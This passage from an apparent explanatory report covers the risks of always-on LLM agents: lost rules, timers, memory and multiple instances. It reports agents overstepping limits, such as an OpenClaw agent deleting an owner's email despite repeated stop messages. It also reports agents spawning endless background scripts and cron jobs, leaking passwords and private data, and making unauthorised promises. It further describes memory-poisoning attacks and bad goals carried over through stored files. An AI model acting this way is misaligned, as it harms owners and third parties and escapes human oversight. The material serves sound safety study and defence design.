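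Less drift also has a downside for safety. Menon and colleagues point out that a model with the goal of deceiving people would currently have trouble keeping up the deception over a long run, but a model that never drifted would not.

### A loop without a task

Szeider (2025) removed the goal in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* His program called the model again as soon as it finished a reply and gave it that reply as a private note for the next cycle. He told the agent in its instructions that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could affect the world only by saving notes and sending messages to the operator, who answered only when it asked something. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

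None of the agents stayed idle. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, based on OpenAI's o3, read up on ant colonies, invented a variant of an algorithm that imitates them, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs, all without being able to run the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent, for example, predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and was wrong. In the other seven runs, the agent turned to philosophy, mostly about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy, which suggests that the difference comes from training.

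No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. That is mildly reassuring, but ten cycles is short, and the agents could reach nothing except a notebook and a person. The instructions also weren't neutral. They described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The experiment still shows that a model will readily come up with a goal if the loop keeps calling it without giving it one. If an assistant had access to a real mailbox, a loop that kept running after the work was done could lead it to take actions nobody asked for.

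### When a summary leaves out a rule

A long run eventually fills the context window. The scaffold then has to shorten the input, often by compaction, in which the model summarises the transcript and the run continues from the summary. In the loop at the start of this section, compaction keeps the rules word for word but keeps the owner's request only as far as the summary includes it.

Suppose the owner writes, "Go through my old mail and suggest what to delete, but don't delete anything until I say so." Several hundred messages later, the summary might read, "The user is clearing out old mail. Reviewed 600 of 2,000 messages, most of them newsletters that can go. Next: continue from message 601." This summary is accurate, but it omits the restriction. The task was kept because it came up at almost every step, while the restriction came up only once, at the beginning. On the next call, the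 model can't tell from its input that a restriction is missing, and deleting the newsletters looks like the natural next step.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described a case like this in February 2026. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue said the agent then lost her original instruction.

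The agent then started deleting her email. Willison published her account with screenshots in which she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that. The agent kept going. One of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

A message to stop is only more text, so it works only if the scaffold puts it into the model's input and the model follows it. The simple loop above would not read such a message until the run was over. A better scaffold checks for new messages between calls, but that may be too late if the model has just started a command that deletes hundreds of emails without further calls to the model.

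The evidence that compaction caused the deletions is Yue's own account. When another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had removed all the ones she could find but might have missed something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also uses cautious wording, stating that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" the emails. But if Yue is right, her practice inbox could not have revealed the problem, because it was too small to need compaction.

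### Overlooking a rule that is still there

A restriction can also lose its effect while it is still in the input. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* with 103 scenarios in which nobody tries to trick the agent. The tasks include managing email, files and money. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a task with a safety rule, such as cleaning up an inbox but asking before deleting anything. The conversation moves on to other harmless topics, and later the user tells the agent to resume the task. In some versions the user repeats the rule at that point, and in others the rule appears only earlier in the conversation.

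When the user repeated the rule or the conversation in between was short, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in about 1% of runs. When the conversation was long and the user gave no reminder, it did so in 12.4% of runs. Compaction can't explain the increase, because the long conversations were only about 6,000 tokens and the rule was still in the text.

Shen and colleagues call it GHOST when an agent completes a task safely with a reminder but unsafely without one. This happened in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's matched pairs of runs. Among the other six models, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

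Their mathematics is the earlier calculation turned around. If an agent has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of breaking a rule at each opportunity, then the probability that it does so at least once in $n$ opportunities is

$$P \ge 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each opportunity carries a 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one reaches 87% after 200 opportunities. If the agent runs forever, a violation becomes practically certain unless the risk shrinks fast enough that the individual risks add up to a finite total. Repairing nine errors in ten helps much less here, because an agent that permanently deletes the wrong email can't recover it, even if it notices the mistake.

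Shen and colleagues also tested a defence that stores each safety rule outside the conversation and puts it back into the input when a related task comes up, so the model doesn't have to find the rule again. A separate program then checks every proposed action against the rules before the scaffold carries it out. With this defence, GPT-5.5 had no GHOST failures, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. On Qwen3.5-4B, a simple reminder in the prompt reduced the failure rate only from 27.8% to 23.3%. Checking the actions reduced it to 1.7%, even without putting the rules back into the input.

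## What changes when a timer or an event starts the model instead of a person?

After a run ends, a timer or an incoming message can start the next one with no one present, so the assistant seems to its owner to be always on.

### Waking, working and going back to sleep

Anthropic's guide to always-on agents describes a repeating cycle. An event arrives, the scaffold starts a run, and the agent does the task and saves a record of what happened. Nothing then calls the model until the next event.

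Suppose the printing firm's corrected invoice reaches the mailbox assistant at 2:10 a.m. The mail server notifies the scaffold, which builds an input from the assistant's rules, its saved notes and the new email. The model compares the invoice with the quote, finds that they now match and calls a tool to file the invoice. The scaffold then saves a note that the bill is ready to pay. A minute later nothing is running, but to the owner, who reads about it at breakfast, the assistant appears to have been running all night.

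Anthropic lists five parts that make this possible: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Without the inbox, every source of events would call the agent directly. Two events that arrive together can then start competing runs, so the printing firm might get two different replies, and a crash can lose an event. With an inbox, each source adds its event to a stored list, and a separate program called a worker picks events up from there. The list also records each event's status, which helps prevent the agent from handling the same event twice. The drawback is that an owner who kills the program in a panic may find the unfinished event still waiting after a restart.

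Timers have to be stored too, because an ordinary timer inside a program disappears when the program stops. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains that the scheduler saves its jobs to a file and runs in the Gateway, "not inside the model". The Gateway is the program that connects the model to its tools and chat apps.

The saved notes in the invoice example are the agent's memory. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking, and they are harder to arrange when nobody is there to answer. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes one solution. If the owner has told OpenClaw to ask before running commands, an agent needs approval to set up a permanent watcher (a program that monitors something and wakes the agent). If the request expires unanswered, OpenClaw doesn't save the watcher. But owners can also let agents run commands unattended, and then no approval request appears.

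Finally, the outbox delivers the agent's work to the user. In a chat, the reply appears in front of the user who asked for it. After a run at two in the morning, the scaffold has to determine whether to wake the user, leave a message or stay silent.

Noah Smith's 2023 argument that keeping a model running would cost too much has also weakened. Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in always-on agents partly to better judgment in its latest models and partly to lower costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

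### Heartbeats and cron jobs

OpenClaw originally had two kinds of timer. A heartbeat is a regular check for anything that needs attention, and a cron job runs a specific task at a set time.

| | Heartbeat | Cron job |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Every 30 minutes by default | At a set time, at intervals or once |
| What the model receives | A general instruction to follow a checklist | The instruction for that job |
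| Which transcript it uses | The main conversation by default | The main conversation or a fresh one |
| Typical use | Looking for urgent email | Sending a briefing at 7 am |

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* quotes the full default instruction, which tells the agent to read its checklist, a file called HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the agent should answer with a fixed code, which the scaffold discards. If the checklist exists but is empty, OpenClaw skips the run. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and "the model decides what to do". This is uncomfortably similar to Szeider's experiment with agents that had no task.

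The scaffold sends this instruction as a user message, so the model receives it in the same form as a request from its owner. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the same design in another agent, Hermes, where the heartbeat "fires as a normal user turn" whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed. The regular timing can help outside investigators distinguish these runs from ones that a person prompted.

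A heartbeat in the main conversation has everything the owner said earlier in its input, including tasks that are long finished, and OpenClaw instructs the agent by default not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". Using a fresh session avoids that problem and, by OpenClaw's estimate, reduces the tokens per heartbeat from about 100,000 to between 2,000 and 5,000. But a fresh session also lacks any restriction that the owner mentioned only in conversation. If the owner wrote "don't answer my landlord this week" in the chat, a job that starts in a fresh session the next morning may well answer the landlord.

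Later in 2026 OpenClaw merged the two kinds of timer. OpenClaw's *Automation* now treats recurring checks as ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own instructions and history. This should at least make it easier for an owner to tell which job did what.

### Who asked for this run?

When a person sets the schedule, every run comes from a human request, though the request may be old. An owner who asks for a briefing at seven every morning has asked for all the briefings. But the owner hasn't seen the emails that future briefings will cover, so they have approved a type of work and not any particular action. Software can limit the damage from a single run. When an agent's job runs in a fresh session, OpenClaw stops it after 60 minutes unless the owner has set a different limit, but this doesn't limit the number of runs.

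An outside event can start a run that nobody meant to start. Anthropic gives the example of a company that maintains the same software library in two programming languages. Whenever a developer's change to one version is accepted, Claude translates the change and proposes it for the other. The developer may not know this will happen. A run can also start without any human action, as when OpenClaw monitors a log file and wakes the agent each time a line contains "ERROR".

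When email can trigger the assistant, anyone who knows its address can start a run and write part of its input, including people the owner has never met. OpenClaw offers an email plugin that checks the sender first and has the agent read the message in a separate session.

An agent can also arrange its own future runs. In the most limited version, it chooses only the time. During a scheduled job, an OpenClaw agent can request its next check in, say, 30 minutes, and the scheduler adjusts the request to fit the owner's limits. A related chat command repeats a prompt at intervals the agent chooses, between one minute and one hour.

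An agent has more freedom if it also writes the instruction. The software company Docker provides a scheduling tool that stores an agent's instruction and returns it when it is due, but only while the session is open. In Cloudflare's sample code for a project manager, the model splits a goal into steps, and the program schedules each step as soon as the previous one succeeds. The model writes every instruction except the original goal. An OpenClaw owner can get a similar effect by telling the agent to replace its heartbeat checklist whenever the list is out of date.

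This weakens Boudry's reply that language models will sit there until somebody asks them something. The reply is reassuring because it suggests that a person wanted each answer. Suppose the mailbox assistant writes to the printing firm on Monday and schedules an instruction for Thursday: "If there is no corrected invoice, chase the firm." On Thursday the model follows that instruction, which it wrote itself. If the firm still hasn't answered, the assistant might schedule a sterner message for Friday and a threat to withhold payment for the week after. The owner wrote only the first prompt, asking for a query about an invoice, and may end up in a dispute with a supplier even though the model only ever responded to prompts.

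As an agent keeps scheduling its own wake-ups, the original human request becomes a less reliable guide to what the agent is doing. The agent still isn't independent of people, because its owner started the chain and can set limits on it. OpenClaw once went further, with an experimental feature that extracted follow-up tasks from conversations and delivered them through the heartbeat. The developers removed it in version 2026.8.1, and anyone who wants a reminder now has to create a scheduled job explicitly.

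### How a small risk adds up

Timers also increase the number of chances for something to go wrong. A heartbeat every half hour means 48 runs a day, or 17,520 a year. Suppose that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful act, independent of the others. By the same formula as for broken safety rules, the chance of at least one harmful act in a year is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{17{,}520} \approx 0.83$$

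Someone who sends the same agent five prompts a day starts only 1,825 runs a year, which gives a chance of about 17%.

| Pattern of use | Runs per year | Chance of at least one harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Every half hour, day and night | 17,520 | 83% |
| Every half hour from 8 am to 10 pm | 10,220 | 64% |
| Every hour, day and night | 8,760 | 58% |
| Five prompts a day | 1,825 | 17% |

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented for the example, so the results are not estimates for a real agent. The calculation also assumes that every scheduled run happens. OpenClaw skips heartbeats when the checklist is empty and postpones them when the agent is busy, so the true number of runs would often be lower.

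It also assumes that a heartbeat is as risky as a request from a person. On most heartbeats the agent probably finds nothing to do, and a run in which it reads a short list and stops has few opportunities for harm. The yearly risk would match that of five prompts a day if each heartbeat were 9.6 times safer than a prompt. That seems quite possible for an agent that only reads the inbox, but less likely for one that can delete messages and send replies.

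The weakest assumption is that harmful runs are independent of each other. Suppose one owner in a hundred has written a bad checklist that leads the agent to do something harmful in 1% of its runs, while the other 99 agents never do any harm. The average risk per run is still 1 in 10,000, but only about 1% of owners suffer any harm in a year. Each of those owners can expect about 175 harmful acts that year because the same mistake keeps recurring, whereas a person at the keyboard would probably have stopped after the first.

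Nobody is watching most scheduled runs. A third of the half-hourly heartbeats fall between midnight and eight in the morning. By default, the OpenClaw heartbeat sent no messages to outside chat apps, and the chat history hid both the heartbeat prompts and the replies that reported nothing to do. Those settings are sensible, since few people want 48 routine messages a day, but they also make it less likely that a person will notice a harmful act in time to stop it. If a person who sends five prompts a day catches nine harmful acts in ten before they take effect, the yearly risk falls from 17% to about 2%. The heartbeat gets no such reduction unless the scaffold requires approval or something else checks the agent's actions.

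### Two weeks with OpenClaw agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what such agents do when people are free to provoke them. Six OpenClaw agents, four based on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, ran day and night on separate virtual machines. They had email accounts, access to a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access, and they could rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The aim was to find which failures were possible, so the study provides little evidence of how common they are.

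The results on self-scheduling were reassuring, because people started most of the agents' actions. The agents could have written to-do lists into their heartbeat files or scheduled jobs, then worked through them unprompted. They rarely or never did this, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when the owner had told them to act autonomously. Faulty timers partly explain this, because scheduled tasks often failed to start. An upgrade during the study fixed some of these bugs, but Shapira and colleagues still saw no such planning without explicit instructions.

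The agents were much more willing to leave something running when a request was open-ended. In four trials, someone other than the owner tried to draw them into endless loops. In the first attempt, which failed, an agent called Ash was asked to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped.

In the second trial, the person asked Ash to write the time of its last check into its heartbeat file and to monitor whether the entry was out of date. Ash wrote two background scripts with no end condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When the person asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later. It then offered to build a larger version and left the two scripts running.

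Scripts like these can keep running after the agent's schedule ends. OpenClaw warns that disabling a watcher doesn't stop ordinary background processes, which someone has to find and end separately. Cutting off the agent's access to the model wouldn't stop them either, because they run without it.

In the third trial, an agent called Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

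In the fourth trial, the person told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days. They designed a coordination procedure that nobody had asked for, and Flux created a cron job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. This is a modest case of an agent arranging its own future runs, although the person's instruction to keep replying gave it a reason to.

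The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat with a full conversation history. The two figures may not measure the same things, but the bill was clearly small, so an owner who looked only at costs could easily miss such a loop.

Agents that run whenever a message arrives can also have trouble stopping. A researcher correctly complained that Ash had published names without consent, and rejected each remedy as inadequate until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it couldn't block incoming messages, so each time somebody new addressed it, the scaffold called the model and Ash answered again.

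Shapira and colleagues designed the loop trials after an earlier incident in which two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly. The owner panicked and took Flux down, but it turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make the agents write more.

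## What risks does memory add when it carries over from one run to the next?

A timer can start the mailbox assistant on Thursday, but the assistant needs a stored note of what the printing firm promised on Monday. Memory also lets a mistake in one run affect another run weeks later, when the email that led to the mistake is no longer in the model's input.

### Files, searches and summaries

The simplest kind of memory is a set of text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model's only memory is what the agent saves to disk, and "there is no hidden state". Lasting facts and decisions go into MEMORY.md, which the scaffold loads at the start of every session. Observations go into a separate file for each day.

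Larger collections usually need a database with a search function. The scaffold converts each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new input, and retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest to the input's. A search for "late invoice" can then find a note about an overdue bill.

A third design keeps running summaries. The model condenses older material, as in compaction, but the summary carries over to later runs. Some systems also keep the original text. Others discard it, so nobody can check the summary against it. Many agents combine these designs, and OpenClaw uses parts of all three.

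Suppose the printing firm writes on Monday that it will send a corrected invoice by Wednesday. The assistant adds a line to Monday's file: "Corrected invoice due Wednesday. Don't pay the old one." If the owner starts a new session on Tuesday, OpenClaw loads that day's notes and the previous day's, so the line is in the model's input whether or not it is relevant. By Thursday, Monday's file no longer loads automatically, so the model has to search for the note. It will do so only if something in its input, such as an instruction to check unpaid bills, gives it a reason to. If it finds the note and no new invoice, it writes to the firm.

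The note can also become permanent. A scheduled OpenClaw process called dreaming scores recent notes and moves the best ones into MEMORY.md. To qualify, a note must have come up often enough and in enough different searches. After that, it is part of every session. If the corrected invoice arrived on Wednesday but the note wasn't updated, the assistant might keep asking for an invoice it already has.

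A note can also drop out of the model's input while it is still on disk. When MEMORY.md gets too long, OpenClaw leaves the file intact but shortens the copy that it sends to the model. An owner who opens the file may find a rule there that the model never received.

### The same prompt in month three

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, describe a reply $y$ from an agent with memory like this:

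$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\ r(x,\ell))$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ is the new input, and $r(x,\ell)$ is the material that the memory system retrieves for that input after $\ell$ earlier interactions. The model and the prompt can stay the same while $r$ changes. An assistant that handles 45 emails a day has had about 4,000 interactions after three months. It may then answer a question differently than it did in its first week, and a safety test before launch covers only the first-week behavior.

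Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "temporal integrity" to mean whether a system stays safe across sessions and memory updates. They warn that memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that an agent stores something from a passing exchange and later treats it as established knowledge.

### Why a rising count proves little

To test for risks from memory that carries over, Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an agent through the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and counted the agent's harmful replies. The mailbox contained 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. The number of violations rose as the agent worked through the emails. The violations included leaks of private information and promises the agent had no authority to make.

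But the number of violations also rose for an agent with no memory. As Enron headed for collapse, more email came in and the subjects became more sensitive, so any agent would have had more chances to go wrong. The agent with memory did produce more violations than the one without, but the rise over time was no evidence that its growing memory caused it.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. They fed an agent the first $\ell$ emails, froze its memory, and had it answer 40 test emails. They then reset it, fed it 200 more emails than before, and gave it the same 40 test emails. The same model also answered each test email without any memory.

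A reply counted as a memory-induced violation only if an AI judge found it unsafe, the judge found the reply without memory safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. The measure $q(\ell)$ is the share of test emails for which this happened:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\text{test emails with a memory-induced violation after } \ell \text{ interactions}}{\text{all test emails}}$$

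### Which memory designs did worst?

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented streams of about 4,000 emails each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the invented streams, the designs that search widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, or 12 to 20 of the 40 test emails. The rate for a short buffer that holds only the most recent items stayed flat, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates were lower on Enron, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were the same.

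A wide search of memory finds material that resembles the question but belongs to someone else. At the medical practice, for example, the assistant has months of notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart problems. A second diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. This happens even though every part of the memory system worked as intended and the second patient asked an ordinary question.

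Summaries can create a different problem by merging separate facts into a new one. In another example, one email lists £15,000 in severance pay for employee A, and a second lists £25,000 for employee B. The memory system condenses these into a range for European staff. When employee C asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have higher violation rates than designs that retrieved the original text.

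The rise could also have come from the order of the emails, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled them. The upward trend mostly remained, even when they shuffled every email individually. One design, which arranges memories in a tree, did much better after a full shuffle, so order matters for some systems, but the main cause seems to be the amount of stored material.

An assistant with a short buffer would forget a promise made on Monday once enough new mail had arrived, so a short buffer is less safe than it looks. Searching older notes can find the right one from last month, but the same search can also return a note about the wrong patient.

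Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against treating these rates as estimates of how often deployed agents fail. For the main stress test, they chose emails that had already caused a violation in at least one design during a trial run. Randomly chosen emails produced the same upward trend at lower levels.

The AI judge was also too strict. When a person checked 855 pairs of replies, the judge had labelled 161 as memory-induced violations, and the person agreed with only 81 of them. The judge missed none, so the published rates are upper limits. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors cannot explain the trend, since they don't depend on how much memory has built up. That's plausible but not certain, because memory does affect the errors in some way. The judge wrongly flagged about 17% of the safe replies written with memory and only 5% of those written without it.

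### An agent that obeys its own bad note

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents like OpenClaw, which can do damage by following instructions they wrote for themselves. In their example, a developer asks the agent to write a health check, a script that tests whether a company's services are running. The agent writes the script and saves a note on how to use it. Suppose one step in the note prints a service's settings, including its password, to confirm the connection. When the developer asks for the health check in a later session, the agent follows the note, and the password ends up in the chat or in a log file.

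The developer asked for a health check both times and never approved the exposure, so this is a harm of autonomy. The mistake may have been easier to notice in the first run, when the agent was still working out what the script should do. By the second run it looks like an established procedure, and nothing in the note shows whether anyone reviewed it.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues put recognisable fake passwords into the agent's files and searched its replies, saved files and logs for them, so the experiment needed no AI judge. They tried 20 tasks of this kind with four models on OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw. In each task, they kept the unsafe note the same and varied only the amount of harmless material around it, from nothing to 20,000 tokens of routine notes about software work.

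Exposure became more common as memory grew in all seven tested combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. The rate at which GPT-5.4 exposed passwords levelled off at 10% of tasks on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, so the scaffold made a difference as well as the model.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. A long memory may draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions, much as a long conversation made GPT-5.5 overlook rules in the GHOST experiment. Routine notes about settings and services may also make handling passwords seem normal. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because all the added material was about that kind of work. Adding notes on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have helped. Each rate is also based on only 20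 tasks, so a single task changes it by five percentage points.

An agent can also save something it made up. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) calls this memory contamination and finds that the errors compound as later steps build on them. Deleting rarely used notes doesn't solve the problem, because a false note can be used often. Checking facts for consistency before the agent saves them reduced contamination by 32% and 27% on two sets of real conversations with one model. The check also rejected some true facts that the conversation had only implied.

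### Catching a bad memory before the reply

Memory can cause a violation only if the scaffold first retrieves the harmful material. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore built a monitor that runs before the model writes its reply. It compares the people and details in the new email with those in each retrieved note, and also uses the notes' age and similarity. If it predicts a violation, the scaffold can remove the suspicious notes, have the model answer without memory, or send the case for verification.

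The monitor caught 97.0% of violations for the medical practice and 98.4% for the registrar, but it also raised many false alarms. The published scores imply that only about 54% of its warnings were correct for the practice and 40% for the registrar. A clinic might accept that to protect its patients, but an assistant that often answers without its memory loses much of the memory's benefit.

The monitor's test covered only office assistants. In the health-check example, the note belongs to the right developer and matches the request, so comparing names and subjects would probably not reveal anything wrong.

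### Notes that an outsider planted

Anyone who can get the agent to read their text can exploit the same mechanism. Without memory, a malicious instruction on a web page can affect only the current conversation, but if the agent saves the instruction as a useful fact or procedure, it can affect later ones too.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can influence an agent through its memory, possibly without ever contacting it directly. The agent reads a page or document during ordinary work and stores something from it. The session ends, and the page may disappear. Days or weeks later, a related request leads the memory system to retrieve the note, and the model chooses its next action partly based on it. A filter that examines only the current message can't connect the original page to the later action.

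Each step can fail, so the chance of harm is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Reported success rates can be misleading when they count only the cases in which the memory system retrieved the planted entry. One attack in the survey worked 76.6% of the time in those cases, but only 35.6% of the time overall.

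Planted material can look more trustworthy once it is stored, because a summary may leave out the source or turn a tentative claim into a plain statement. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related effect in which a standard toxicity filter rated an agent's summary of abusive messages as clean, but agents that received the summary still wrote hostile replies.

Removing a harmful memory is hard because copies of the original note may remain in summaries, search indexes and learned procedures. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent had built new skills on top of harmful ones. Removing only the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

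Thorough deletion can also remove useful information. LinEra, an erasure system in the same survey, makes every memory derived from a deleted source unreadable. When the agent had summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of its derived memories, and its score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised only four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score barely changed. Shorter summaries keep unrelated facts apart, so deleting one source erases less unrelated information.

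OpenClaw tries to stop planted notes earlier by recording where memory files came from and not automatically loading those it has marked as untrusted. The dreaming process also keeps untrusted material out of MEMORY.md. This protection depends on correct labels, which are hardest to maintain when the agent mixes an outsider's words with its own.

### Passwords, permissions and promises

Much of what carries over between runs isn't memory in the usual sense. In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues also include records that determine what an agent can do, may do or still has to do. The mailbox assistant might keep the following:

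| Kind of state | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | An access token for the mailbox | It still works after the owner has withdrawn consent |
| Permission | Approval to pay small bills this month | The agent relies on it next month |
| Open task | "Invoice query unresolved" | The agent keeps chasing a firm that has answered |
| Trigger | An alarm for Thursday | It goes off when the reason for it has passed |
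| Outside commitment | A promise to pay by Friday | The agent loses its record, but the firm still expects the money |

Old permissions can do harm when they carry over from one run to the next, so somebody has to make them expire. An agent that starts from nothing each time doesn't have this problem. Permissions can also grow. Ding and colleagues describe how a preference for fast checkout, repeated over many conversations, can gradually turn into permission to buy things without asking, although the user never agrees to that at any point.

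Writing a limit into memory helps only if the model follows it. An owner might save the note, "You may pay bills under €100 until 31 October." On 1 November the note is still in the file, and the model has to notice that the permission has expired. OpenClaw suggests recording such conditions but says that memory "does not enforce policy". For firm limits, it recommends approval settings and sandboxing, which restricts what the agent can access. A payment tool that rejects every transfer after 31 October enforces the limit even if the model misreads the note.

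Promises and payments are harder to undo because they exist outside the agent. Suppose the assistant pays the printing firm and then crashes. The owner restores a backup from an hour earlier, which shows the bill as unpaid, so the assistant pays it again. The bank may have a safeguard against duplicate requests, but the model may phrase the second request slightly differently, so it looks new. Ding and colleagues cite work that recommends recording outside actions and, after a restart, replaying the record instead of sending the requests again.

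Researchers have paid these risks relatively little attention. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, 269 dealt with retrieving stored material, but only 72 covered what gives that material authority to influence an action, and 27 included a way to roll back the effects of a bad record.

### A new model with the old files

An agent's owner can replace its model and keep everything else. OpenClaw can import memory files from other assistants, including Codex and Claude Code, so one company's model can work with notes written by another company's model. It's not obvious whether the agent is still the same one after such a change.

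Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, argue that it can be. In their account, the lasting agent consists of its recorded identity $I$, its memory $M$ and its "body" $B$, which includes its code, instructions and tools:

$$\mathcal{P} = (I, M, B)$$

The model, harness and computer are all replaceable. In a test, an existing agent was moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity file, memory, software version and 22 earlier task numbers stayed intact.

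The test shows that the records survive such a move, but not that the agent behaves as before, as Zhao and Zhao say. In the earlier formula, the owner has kept $r$ and changed $\pi$. There is reason to expect different behaviour, because models with the same notes exposed passwords at different rates in the password experiment. Results from safety tests of the old model with these files, or of the new model with an empty memory, may not hold for the new model with these files.

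Replacing a misbehaving model might not remove its unwanted goals if its files remain. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Das and colleagues gave agents bad goals through their instructions. The agents could write those goals into stored state, and a later agent adopted them even if it ran on a different model. When the researchers turned off memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

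If an owner copies an agent's files to a second computer, two agents have the same name, the same memories and the same promise to pay the printing firm. Zhao and Zhao point out that copying memory doesn't copy authority. Their system gives one copy the right to continue and rejects work from the old one. But a stray copy with a working password could still act if it bypassed the software that checks who has that right.

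*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) argues that keeping an account and its chat history doesn't settle whether users will regard a changed system as the same agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) connects such questions of identity to accountability. The printing firm has an email from the owner's address and expects its money, and it presumably doesn't care which model made the promise.

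### Reading, editing and erasing

Stored memory also has a safety advantage because people can inspect it. If an outdated note in a text file makes an agent chase an invoice, the owner can find the note and delete it, whereas nobody can read a model's weights that way. This is one reason for the view that agents with readable goals could be safer than agents whose goals are hidden in their weights.

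Companies have built tools for reviewing what agents remember. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets developers export an agent's memories, trace each one to the session it came from and roll back changes. OpenClaw writes summaries of its dreaming process to a separate file for people to review.

Editing an agent's notes can also change what it does. In an experiment described by Lin and colleagues, agents sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less in later sessions.

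Memory can also preserve safety rules. Before OpenClaw compacts a long conversation into a summary, it reminds the agent to save anything important to a file. If the agent had saved Summer Yue's instruction to wait before deleting her email, the rule might not have been lost.

But owners get much of this benefit only if they read the files, and an assistant that works every half hour can write far more than its owner will check. Even careful readers can miss a problem spread over several harmless notes. The registrar's and clinic's assistants could cause trouble by using accurate records for the wrong person.

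Some newer forms of memory aren't readable. To save time, a system can store the model's internal calculations for a text and reuse them later. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that this can lead to different decisions than processing the same visible text again, because the stored calculations carry traces of the context in which the model made them. An owner could therefore read all of the visible text and still not see everything that influences the reply.

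## What changes when many copies of a model work together?

Stored notes let one run of the mailbox assistant continue what an earlier run began. When several instances run at once, they can also leave notes for each other, so the work can continue after any one of them finishes. Two instances of the same model have the same training, but one can get information the other has read only through a message or a file.

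### Orchestrators, peers and shared storage

Suppose the owner wants a list of every unpaid bill in a thousand old messages, and a developer assigns the task to ten instances. In the simplest arrangement, each instance searches a hundred messages and a program joins the ten lists. Nothing compares the lists, so a bill that two instances found in different reminders appears twice.

An orchestrator could catch the duplicate. This is an extra instance that hands out the batches to other instances, called sub-agents, reads the lists they return and queries anything odd. It doesn't have to fit a thousand messages into its context window, but it depends on what the sub-agents report. If one of them leaves out that the owner is disputing a bill, the orchestrator won't have that information.

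Instances can also work as peers, with none in charge. Each shows its list to the others, and they discuss the differences for a few rounds until they agree.

Instances with shared storage write to a common folder and read what others wrote there, so they don't have to run at the same time. A mistake in the folder can last as long as a correct note, just as it can in a single agent's memory.

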